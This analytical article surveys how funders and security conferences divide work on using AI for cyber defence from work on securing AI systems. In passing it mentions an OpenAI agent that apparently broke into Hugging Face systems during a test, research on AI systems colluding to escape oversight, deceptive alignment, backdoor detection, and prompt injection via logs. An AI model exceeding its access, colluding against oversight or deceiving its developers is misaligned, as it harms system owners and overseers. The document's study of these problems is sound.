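In February 2026 OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program moved back towards machine learning for security, on a larger scale. Grantable's grant directory entry, *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, copies OpenAI's notice that it would now "focus on large-scale deployment of our models to accelerate cyber defense". In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to teams that had already found and fixed flaws in open-source software or critical infrastructure.

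OpenAI did this because its models had improved and could now work on a task for hours or even days. It expected other developers, including those of open-weight models, to offer similar abilities soon, and it wanted defenders to use these abilities first.

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first four recipients in April. Socket and Semgrep work on securing the third-party code that programmers build into their products. Experts at Calif and at Trail of Bits, the runner-up in the AI Cyber Challenge, use models to look for flaws. All four companies use a model to protect software in general.

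OpenAI invited ideas "at the intersection of AI and security" in its *Cybersecurity Grant Program application*. That phrase could cover both using AI for security and securing AI, so researchers who protect models could still apply. But the examples were about where AI falls short in security work and where it could help. The form also kept the ban on offensive projects.

Funding work with OpenAI credits, which pay for answers from its models, also favours machine learning for security. A company that scans code can spend the credits directly on its main task, and someone studying prompt injection can use them to test attacks on a finished model. But a lab that wants to change how developers train models, as Breuer's does, needs chips, models it can retrain and salaries for researchers, which the credits don't cover.

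OpenAI's ordinary security budget pays for most of the work of protecting its own models, so the change does not mean that the company cares less about protecting them. The change matters more to university researchers, because one of their possible sources of money now has a narrower focus.

### A billion dollars of access

In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion, a hundred times the previous commitment, for subsidised access to its cybersecurity models and products, along with training, technical help and partnerships. OpenAI hoped defenders would use the $1 billion within six months.

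It gave priority to organisations in the United States with small security budgets, including water companies, electricity grid operators, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. They could use the models to check old code, investigate suspicious activity and test repairs. OpenAI had already offered up to $1 million in free credits and other help to states and water utilities after attacks on US water systems. Some recipients confirmed their repairs without interrupting the water supply.

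Daybreak has two levels. Blue offers OpenAI's main models for common defensive work, and Red offers specialised models to organisations that pass further checks. Thousands of people at 2,000 organisations already had access when OpenAI announced the plan. If those organisations shared the $1 billion equally, each would get $500,000 for half a year, which is probably more than a small water company could use without hiring people to check the results. OpenAI seems aware of this problem, since it began a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among state and local governments, to train defenders and help them confirm what the models find. Axios pointed out that many utilities also need more staff who understand the physical equipment they protect, and credits cannot supply those staff.

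The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the plan came as OpenAI faced more scrutiny, after one of its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. Helping a water company find flaws does not help contain an agent inside OpenAI, but a reader who saw only that OpenAI was spending $1 billion on "AI security" might reasonably think it was addressing both problems.

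The $1 million, $10 million and $1 billion figures measure different things. The first could include cash, the second was all credits, and the third includes training and discounts. Credits also usually cost the seller less than their listed price. For example, if the computing behind $100 of credits costs OpenAI $40, the donation is worth up to $100 to the bank that receives it but costs OpenAI only $40, plus the revenue from any sale it would otherwise have made.

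Discounts are even harder to count. A week after the Daybreak announcement, OpenAI offered verified government bodies Daybreak Blue at half price. If an agency pays $50 for $100 of use, the subsidy is $50, but a company could describe the same deal as $100 of subsidised access. OpenAI's announcement does not explain how such discounts count towards the $1 billion. The figure is good evidence of which direction OpenAI now emphasises, but it does not reliably show how much OpenAI is giving up.

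### Other funders' calls

The title of a funding call can suggest one direction while the text describes the other. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on new technologies, titled its call "Security Technologies for AI-Relevant Systems", which suggests protecting AI. But in its *Request for Proposals*, the institute mainly asks for projects that use AI and related tools to secure digital infrastructure. The first topic listed is AI for finding flaws in software and models, especially in critical infrastructure.

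The examples of past grants are closer to the title than to the text. One grant paid for a study of how cryptography could protect AI systems, another for training people to secure companies' language models, a third for a database of AI security incidents, and a fourth for measuring how well language models can hack. None of the four used AI to defend ordinary infrastructure, so an applicant who relied on the examples would get a different impression from one who relied on the text.

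Foresight also wants to fund computing centres that communities or individuals own, so that people can run models outside central control. This could make a service harder for one attacker to shut down. But it conflicts with RAND's advice to keep few copies of valuable weights, since each new centre that stores a secret model gives thieves another place to steal it from. Open-weight models avoid this conflict because their weights are already public. A call for "secure AI" can therefore include projects that make one kind of protection easier and another harder.

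Amazon's *Call for Proposals, AI for Information Security (Spring 2026)* was clearly titled. It listed anomaly detection, incident response and finding flaws, all of which are machine learning for security. Longview Philanthropy was similarly specific about what engineers should build. Its call, worth $2 million to $10 million, asked for designs and prototypes of hardware that could secure model weights, enforce export controls and check whether countries are keeping to agreements on AI. Only the first of these uses protects a model from theft.

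The AI Safety Fund's 2024 call, "Cybersecurity AI Research", mostly fits neither direction. Its stated aim is the safe use of AI in cybersecurity, but most of the suggested projects measure how much AI could help attackers (AI Safety Fund, *RFP*, 2024). They include testing whether a model can find and exploit new flaws, and forecasting how AI will change the number of attacks.

The fund also wanted uplift studies, which compare people working with an AI system to people working without one. Suppose 40 junior security workers try to break into the same practice network. Twelve of the 20 who can use a model succeed, compared with eight of the 20 who have only a search engine. The estimated uplift is 20 percentage points, although groups this small could easily differ by that much by chance. The result also depends on the comparison group. If the second group had an expert coach, the gap might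 disappear, which would show that the model was about as useful as a coach. The fund therefore asked for carefully chosen comparison groups and participants with realistic skills.

These studies, like other tests of hacking ability, could serve either direction, so it makes sense for a funder to treat measurement as a separate subject.

The AI Safety Fund planned to support eight to ten projects in biosecurity and cybersecurity together, at $350,000 to $600,000 each. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported 11 grantees and more than $5 million in December 2025, but by then the total also included research on AI agents and synthetic content, so it is not a measure of cybersecurity spending. The Forum, which took over the fund in June 2025, now plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles, according to its *AI Safety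 Fund*.

### Coefficient Giving's two routes

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has listed work on securing models in at least two places. Its 2025 *Request for Proposals* on technical safety offered about $40 million over five months and listed 21 research areas. Five were under "Adversarial machine learning", including jailbreaks, backdoors and alternatives to adversarial training.

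The funder's main worry was models that develop harmful goals of their own, although the heading suggests protection from criminals. It was especially interested in inputs that make a model misbehave during normal use, without an attack. In another of the five areas, researchers test whether several AI systems could work together to escape human oversight. Researchers in these areas use security methods, such as having one team try to break what another has built, but they often aim to protect people from the model.

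The call had no area for using AI in cyberdefence. One of its areas covered methods to erase dangerous knowledge from models, such as knowledge of software exploits. A model without that knowledge would be safer to release but less useful to the teams that OpenAI pays to find flaws. One answer is to remove the knowledge from public models and keep it in restricted ones.

Coefficient Giving may still consider AI cyberdefence important. The funder wrote that the list favoured subjects its evaluators knew well and did not rank them by importance. It also says that it looks for problems others neglect, and companies were already paying for cyberdefence tools.

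Coefficient Giving included protection for model weights in a different call, its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026. That call listed "cybersecurity for model weights" and security standards for AI developers under technical governance, and it named rewards for reporting flaws in AI systems as an example of a suitable project. An engineer who wanted to improve security for model weights would have had to apply under governance, while a colleague studying backdoors applied under technical safety. This division is reasonable if the funder expects standards and regulation to improve weight security, but an applicant could easily miss it.

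Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The three figures are comparable because they cover the same mixture of technical safety, security and training people for the field. They do not show how much went to using machine learning for security or to securing machine learning systems. The 2026 figure is similar in size to OpenAI's $1 billion, but it is mostly grants, while OpenAI's is largely access to its own products.

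### How experts ranked the priorities

Gekker and colleagues' 2026 agenda was partly a guide for funders. It defined AI security broadly enough to include both using machine learning for security and securing machine learning systems in one scored list. The result depends heavily on how the researchers scored the entries.

The researchers began with five interviews and a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) added ideas and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Seven other experts then estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing work on it. The final list had 68 projects.

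Gekker and colleagues did not average the ratings directly. They first converted the five possible ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions the experts had used when scoring. If seven of ten experts give a project 4 and three give it 5, its importance is (7 × 10 + 3 × 100) / 10 = 37. Nearly all of that comes from the three highest ratings. They then calculated cost-effectiveness:

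cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project. If nine similar efforts exist, a tenth gets credit for a tenth of the value.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A shared collection of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |
| Methods for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for top-level red teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 |
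| AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | 0.12 |
| Confidential computing for AI systems | 42.73 | 0.02 |

The collection of resources ranks first for cost-effectiveness, even though it is less than a quarter as important as secure code, because the formula's denominator is about 90 times larger for secure code. A funder with $50,000 might sensibly start with the collection, but one with $50 million would quickly run out of useful things to do there.

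Of the 18 priorities that Gekker and colleagues selected, secure code generation is the only one explicitly about using AI for defense. It ranked fifth for importance, but the exact rank means little with so few experts. If all 14 experts rated it, changing one rating from 4 to 5 would have raised its score by about 6.4 and put it first, while changing one from 5 to 4 would have put it tenth.

These experts rated one use of AI for defence about as highly as hardware that protects model weights, but the result does not show that they rejected the other uses. Gekker and colleagues published scores for only the 20 leading projects, so readers cannot tell how many of the other 48 involved using AI for defence. Some of the selected priorities also serve both kinds of work. For example, sharing information about incidents covers attacks on AI and attacks that use it.

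The formula may also undervalue tools that find flaws. Many companies build them, so a new project would score badly for cost-effectiveness, however important it was. Dividing the credit equally makes more sense when ten groups are trying to write the same standard than when they are repairing ten different programs, because each repair has its full value.

Some of the people behind the agenda could profit from its advice. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells red teaming, security assessments and audits to AI companies, and two of those three co-founded the company and own part of it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The projects with the second and third highest raw scores for cost-effectiveness were auditing methods and red-teaming specifications, which are close to what Irregular sells. Another author co-founded a start-up that makes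 monitoring tools for AI agents, the subject of one of the agenda's four themes.

Gekker and colleagues disclosed all this. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to check the method and recommendations for bias. Other people also contributed scores, so there is no good reason to dismiss the ranking, but a funder should get a second opinion before paying for audits based on it. Irregular's business is also largely testing and protecting AI systems, so any bias the company introduced would probably favour securing machine learning over using it for defence.

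### Separate programmes in government

DARPA has usually given each direction its own programme. GARD, which began in 2019, looked for ways to protect models from deceptive inputs. Earlier defences had often worked against only one kind of attack, and DARPA wanted defences that worked against many. GARD's researchers released shared tools for testing defences and a collection of photographs of printed patches designed to fool object-recognition models. A later programme, SABER, assembles a team to attack the AI in military systems and find its weaknesses before an enemy does.

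DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge used machine learning for security, as does its CASTLE programme, which trains AI agents to defend computer networks. Keeping such programmes separate from those that secure machine learning systems lets DARPA judge each by a suitable test. It can count the flaws a system repairs in one programme and measure how often a model makes mistakes under attack in another.

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a programme called TrojAI in 2019 to detect backdoors in trained models. NIST ran each team's detectors on models the team had not seen, about half of which contained a planted backdoor. For each model, the detector estimated the probability that it had a backdoor. Some detectors searched for a trigger that would change the model's answers. Others were classifiers trained on the weights of clean and tampered models, and these belong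 to both directions because they use machine learning to secure machine learning systems.

Testing detectors on equal numbers of clean and tampered models is a good way to compare them, but it makes them look more useful than they would be in practice. Suppose a detector catches 95% of tampered models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. When half the models have been tampered with, 95% of its alarms are real. When only one model in 1,000 has been tampered with, about 2% are. An intelligence agency that checks a few important models can investigate every alarm, but a website that hosts a million models cannot.

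The UK's AI Security Institute does not fit this division, despite its name. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it also announced a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to work on the risk of losing control of AI, and in July 2025 it launched a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research. The National Cyber Security Centre, a separate body, is the country's main source of advice on protecting computers, including those that run AI.

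Most of the institute's cybersecurity work is testing. In April 2026 OpenAI gave it and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate the model's hacking abilities and its safeguards. Testing the safeguards helps to secure machine learning, but measuring the hacking abilities does not by itself fit either direction. Neither kind of test uses a model to defend software, so the word "Security" in the institute's name is not a reason for a start-up with a new intrusion detector to expect support.

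The critical infrastructure section of *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, covers both using AI for security and securing AI. It describes AI as an excellent defensive tool for operators with little money, and warns that attackers may target the AI those operators use. But the actions it recommends mainly address weaknesses in AI. They include a centre for sharing information on AI security threats and guidance for companies on dealing with flaws specific to AI. A year later, OpenAI's access plan offered AI tools for defence to the same kinds of operator.

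The plan also calls for military and intelligence AI that can withstand poisoned data and malicious inputs, and for the government to help AI developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. Gekker and colleagues see a gap here, because the United States has not said what it would do to a country that stole an American company's model weights, and no government office is responsible for working out a response. Their experts gave a policy to deter such theft the highest importance score of any project, although they disagreed about it more than most of the other leading projects. Such a policy would secure machine learning through sanctions and diplomacy rather than new technology.

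The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, have divided the work most clearly. Their *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence* describes a planned paper that will concentrate on protecting AI systems and give less attention to AI as a tool for attackers or defenders. The paper will cover where ordinary security methods fall short for AI and which research could help. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of US academic research, requested the two-day meeting in April 2026 that will inform the paper. A separate study will cover what AI means for cybersecurity in general, according to D'Amico (2026) in *Securing AI Systems*.

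This helps a funder see what research on protecting models is missing, because flaw-finding tools will not crowd it out. Some systems, however, need both studies. A bank's security agent is a defensive tool, but an attacker can mislead it through the logs it reads. Speakers at the April meeting discussed how to secure agents, so the paper may well cover this weakness. Whether banks should rely on such agents at all is a question for the other study, and answering it will require knowing how easily attackers can fool them.

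## How conferences have sorted the papers

Computer science researchers often publish their results at conferences. The organisers issue a call for papers listing the topics they want, and a programme committee of other researchers reviews the submissions. Organisers can reject a paper on an unsuitable topic without review, which is called desk rejection. Some conferences accept papers both on using machine learning for security and on securing machine learning systems, and label which is which. Others concentrate on one. Some of the largest conferences classify papers by the kind of system they help to defend.

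### AISec's two halves

AISec, a workshop held alongside the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), began with machine learning for security. Its first call, which appears in IEEE Cipher's *Past Conferences and Journal Special Issues* (2008), described a new field of "security and privacy solutions that leverage AI technologies". The 15 topics included spam, fraud, malware and intrusion detection. None was about attacks on learning systems, although Barreno and colleagues had raised that subject two years earlier.

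They took part anyway, with a position paper on open problems in the security of learning. The publication database dblp lists nine papers in *1st AISecCCS 2008* (2008), and only theirs has a title about protecting a learning system. The next year's call, which Kruegel (2009) sent to a security mailing list as *Call For Papers*, was for "AI-informed approaches" to much the same problems.

The topic list that Zannone (2012) circulated in *AISec 2012* began with "Adversarial Learning", but the text above it still invited papers on using AI for security. In AISec's *7th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2014), the organisers wrote that adversaries might try to mislead or evade learning systems, and sorted the topics into theory, security applications and "security-related AI problems".

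Those headings did not separate the two directions very well. At the *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (AISec 2025), the organisers listed "Securing AI agents" under security applications, alongside spam detection. They also put papers on prompt injection and on suspicious logins in one session, "AI/ML Security & Attacks". Both directions competed for a single best paper award, which went to a paper on detecting phishing emails.

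At the *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (AISec 2026), the organisers finally split the day into a morning on "AI for Security and Privacy" and an afternoon on "Security and Privacy of AI". Each half had its own keynote, four short talks, a poster session and an award. Pasquini and colleagues won the morning's award for Mantis, their trap for AI agents that hack. The afternoon's award went to a study of how guardrails and automated jailbreak tools leak data.

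Even with clear labels, some of the sorting is debatable. Mantis, for example, counts as ordinary security under the two-question test. The morning keynote was about stopping AI agents from oversharing information or following hidden instructions, which sounds like an afternoon subject. Part of the afternoon keynote covered getting models to write more secure code, which is machine learning for security.

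The 2026 topic list also has a new heading, "AI Safety and Trustworthiness". It includes hallucination (confident false answers) and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. These problems don't require an outside attacker, so neither direction covers them well. The heading also includes tests of dangerous capabilities, so papers that measure hacking ability could go there. But the organisers list the use of language models for automated hacking under a different heading, so anyone submitting such a paper still has to choose between the two.

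A second workshop called AISEC met in Trento in September 2026. Its full name, *International Workshop on Security for AI Systems and AI for Systems Security*, shows that it takes both kinds of paper.

### Conferences centred on one direction

The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) is mainly for people who study how to protect machine learning systems. The organisers of the third conference, in 2025, wanted to improve understanding of "vulnerabilities inherent to machine learning". Topics for the fourth, in 2026, include attacks on machine learning, defences against them, privacy, and verification, which can mean proving that no small change to an input will alter a model's answer.

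A paper on making a malware detector harder to fool would easily fit SaTML's list of topics, but one on only making it catch more malware has no obvious place there. SaTML also takes papers on fairness, for example on whether a bank's lending model treats similar applicants alike, and these need not involve an attacker. Its topics all involve studying the model itself.

The Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) asks in its *CFP FAQ* (2025) for "direct application or adaptation" of machine learning and related methods to information security, which would cover work such as phishing filters and intrusion detectors. On its main page (2025), CAMLIS also lists "application and AI security" among the areas of information security it covers, so work on protecting models fits too.

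The conference's 2025 proceedings, PMLR's *Volume 299*, were about as mixed as AISec's programme, although the conference is about applying machine learning to security. Judging by their titles, six of the 14 papers use machine learning for security, on subjects such as malware analysis and anomaly detection. Another six are about attacking, testing or protecting models, including one on backdoors in language models. The last two, on scam calls by AI agents and on managing cloud infrastructure, fit neither direction well.

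CAMLIS may cover defensive tools more than its proceedings suggest, since the organisers choose talks and published papers separately. They also ran a one-day workshop, CAMLIS Red, for field-tested tools such as AI-powered threat detection, and published no proceedings from it.

Other organisers accept both kinds of paper but prefer one. In *Call for Papers*, Verma (2026) invited work to a workshop on security analytics "with an emphasis on applying machine learning" and related methods to security problems, and added that papers on the security of AI systems were "also welcome". An author with a new defence against prompt injection could reasonably submit there, but would probably find more specialists at SaTML.

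### Filing by the system defended

USENIX Security is one of the four leading computer security conferences, along with CCS, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P) and NDSS. For its 2027 conference, USENIX tells authors who apply machine learning to a security problem to choose that problem's field as their paper's primary field. A paper on a new intrusion detector that uses machine learning therefore belongs under network security, and an evaluation of malware analysis that uses machine learning belongs under software security. The "Security of ML" label is for work such as a comparison of prompt injection attacks and defences.

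The rule also covers attacks on defensive tools. A paper that attacks the machine learning in a phishing website detector goes under web security, even though its target is a model. The two-question test would instead put a defence against that attack under securing machine learning, because it makes the detector's model harder to fool.

USENIX says that the conference "remains a systems security venue" and that work on machine learning has to matter to that community. ACM CCS has nearly the same rule for sorting papers. Its organisers explain in the *Call for Papers* that machine learning is now pervasive in security research and that they want each paper to reach the most appropriate track. This makes sense because if every paper that used a model went to machine learning specialists, they would have to review a large part of the conference's submissions, and they would judge intrusion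 detectors without necessarily knowing what realistic network traffic looks like.

The phishing example is harder to justify, but there are two reasons for it. A failed detector harms people who visit fake websites, and a specialist in web security can judge whether criminals could really carry out the attack. Prompt injection is different because it affects language models in many kinds of product. A hidden instruction in a server log that misleads a bank's triage agent is both a prompt injection and an attack on a network defence, and the USENIX examples do not show where a paper on it should go.

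The 2026 call for IEEE S&P, *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*, has no such filing rule, only a list of 33 topics. The four that begin with "ML" are all about securing machine learning: the confidentiality of data in these systems, their integrity and availability, new attacks on them, and ways to verify their properties. Intrusion detection and malware are listed separately, with no mention of method, so a detector that uses machine learning would naturally go under those.

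The three approaches agree about most papers and disagree about attacks on defensive models. In this table, the fields for USENIX come from its own examples, and the others are the closest match in each conference's wording:

| Paper | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | AISec 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new learned intrusion detector | Network security | Intrusion detection and prevention | AI for Security and Privacy |
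| An attack on a phishing website detector's model | Web security | Novel attacks on ML systems | Security and Privacy of AI |
| A comparison of prompt injection attacks and defences | Security of ML | Novel attacks on ML systems, or integrity and availability | Security and Privacy of AI |

The large security conferences also exclude some work on machine learning. At USENIX Security, a paper on robustness must consider an adversary who deliberately tries to affect the system. A paper on making a bank's face recognition resist a printed mask would qualify, but one on making it work in poor light would not. Lin and colleagues also use intent to separate AI security from AI safety, so papers on some topics under AISec's new safety heading could be hard to publish at USENIX Security.

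CCS likewise excludes work on natural noise without clear security implications, purely theoretical machine learning work with no practical security lesson, and collections of examples or trial-and-error probes. A list of 20 prompts that happened to jailbreak one chatbot would probably be excluded as a collection of examples, while an explanation of why the same method works on many chatbots might be accepted. S&P's general rule is looser and requires only a clear application to security or privacy. The organisers kept that rule for 2027 (IEEE S&P, *48th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy*).

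### How many papers go each way

The organisers of AISec 2026 labelled every paper in the programme, and 24 of the 39 (62%) were about the security and privacy of AI. In 2008, one paper in nine was clearly about protecting a learning system. But this is only one workshop, and researchers who build intrusion detectors have many other places to publish.

Counting papers by their USENIX Security labels would be misleading. The count under "Security of ML" would miss attacks on phishing and malware detectors. Machine learning for security has no label of its own, since those papers are spread across network, web, software and systems security. To count the papers in either direction, a researcher has to read at least their abstracts.

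Gustavsson's *The Alchemy of AI and Cybersecurity* describes a study that starts from more than 49,000 papers accepted between 2022 and 2025 by five AI conferences (AAAI, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and five security conferences (CCS, S&P, NDSS, RAID and USENIX Security). Gustavsson picks out the papers relevant to both fields, then records the AI methods they use, the security tasks they address, how they evaluate their results and whether the two communities seem to have worked together.

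The abstract was for a talk about the method and dataset and contains no results, so the 49,000 figure counts all the papers Gustavsson searched, not just those on AI and security. It is also unclear how the study will separate work that uses machine learning for security from work on securing machine learning. The stated aim is to map research on AI for cybersecurity, but papers on fooling image classifiers also involve both fields, and CVPR, a computer vision conference, publishes such papers. If Gustavsson counts them, the total will include a lot of work unrelated to defending networks.

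*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) gives results for a different split, between attack papers and defence papers in AI security:

| Conference | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| S&P | 3.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 |
| CCS | 1.95 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| AAAI | 0.71 |

At USENIX Security, 78% of these papers were about attacks, compared with 45% at NeurIPS. The paper argues that all four security conferences lean toward attacks because security researchers as a community favour them. This is plausible, but published papers alone cannot show whether reviewers prefer attacks or authors submit more attack papers to security conferences.

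Computer vision conferences lean further towards attacks, with 4.64 attack papers per defence paper at CVPR, 10 at ICCV and 17 at ECCV. The ECCV ratio could come from 17 attack papers and a single defence paper, in which case one more defence paper would halve it. The general lean towards attacks is therefore more convincing than the ranking of the conferences. These ratios don't measure how much research uses machine learning to defend other systems.

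### What a label changes for authors

At CCS, each track has its own chairs and committee, so the choice of track largely determines who reviews a paper. Authors must choose one track and justify the choice in a short statement, and they cannot change tracks after registering the paper. Those who choose the track on securing machine learning must also explain why they did not pick a track such as web security. The chairs can move a paper or borrow reviewers from another track, so a paper submitted to the wrong track may still get suitable reviewers.

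A rejection can waste a lot of time. CCS has two rounds of reviewing a year, and authors generally cannot resubmit a first-round rejection in the second. S&P makes authors wait a year from the original submission before resubmitting a rejected paper. At SaTML in 2025, authors had to attach the reviews from a previous rejection and explain how they had responded.

Labels can also affect how much attention a paper gets. AISec chose four papers for short talks from each half of its 2026 programme, which was 27% of the morning's papers and 17% of the afternoon's. The awards went to papers chosen for these talks. If the papers in both halves were equally good, a paper that fit both directions had a better chance of being chosen in the morning.

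A paper's classification matters more when it changes what the paper must include. In the CCS track on securing machine learning, a paper needs a threat model that covers the attackers, the parts of the system they can reach, how widely the attack applies, and how practical it is. Authors can omit the threat model only if they justify doing so. USENIX's guidance on machine learning papers has the same four requirements.

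For a bank's learned intrusion detector, such a threat model might describe a criminal who already controls one employee's laptop and can shape the traffic it sends, including traffic the bank may later use for retraining. The paper would also cover whether the same tricks fool other detectors and whether the criminal can find out which attempts raised an alarm. But at CCS this paper would go to a network security track, where the call for papers does not require the four-part threat model.

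Neither the USENIX guidance nor the CCS call explicitly requires authors to test a defensive tool against an adaptive attacker, someone who knows how the tool works and changes tactics to get past it. CCS comes closest, by requiring evaluations in its machine learning track to match the threat model. A prompt injection defence that is claimed to stop adaptive attackers should therefore be tested against them. A paper on an intrusion detector could still report excellent results on recorded attacks without addressing adaptive attackers, unless a reviewer raised the issue.

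Sorting papers by the system they defend gives a paper on a network attack detector reviewers who understand networks, which is valuable, but it can also separate the paper from the people most likely to ask whether the detector was tested against attacks adapted to it. Leaving out that test would be a serious omission, given how badly most defences did when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to them. CCS could fix this by requiring the same threat model from any paper whose learned model reads input that attackers control, whatever the track.

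The Workshop on Real-world AI Security and Engineering for Cybersecurity Systems (RAISE), held at the ESORICS security conference in 2026, invited papers on how vulnerable AI-based security tools are to attack and on how to evaluate them under realistic conditions. It also welcomed negative results, so researchers could submit a study even if their detector had failed against an adaptive attacker.
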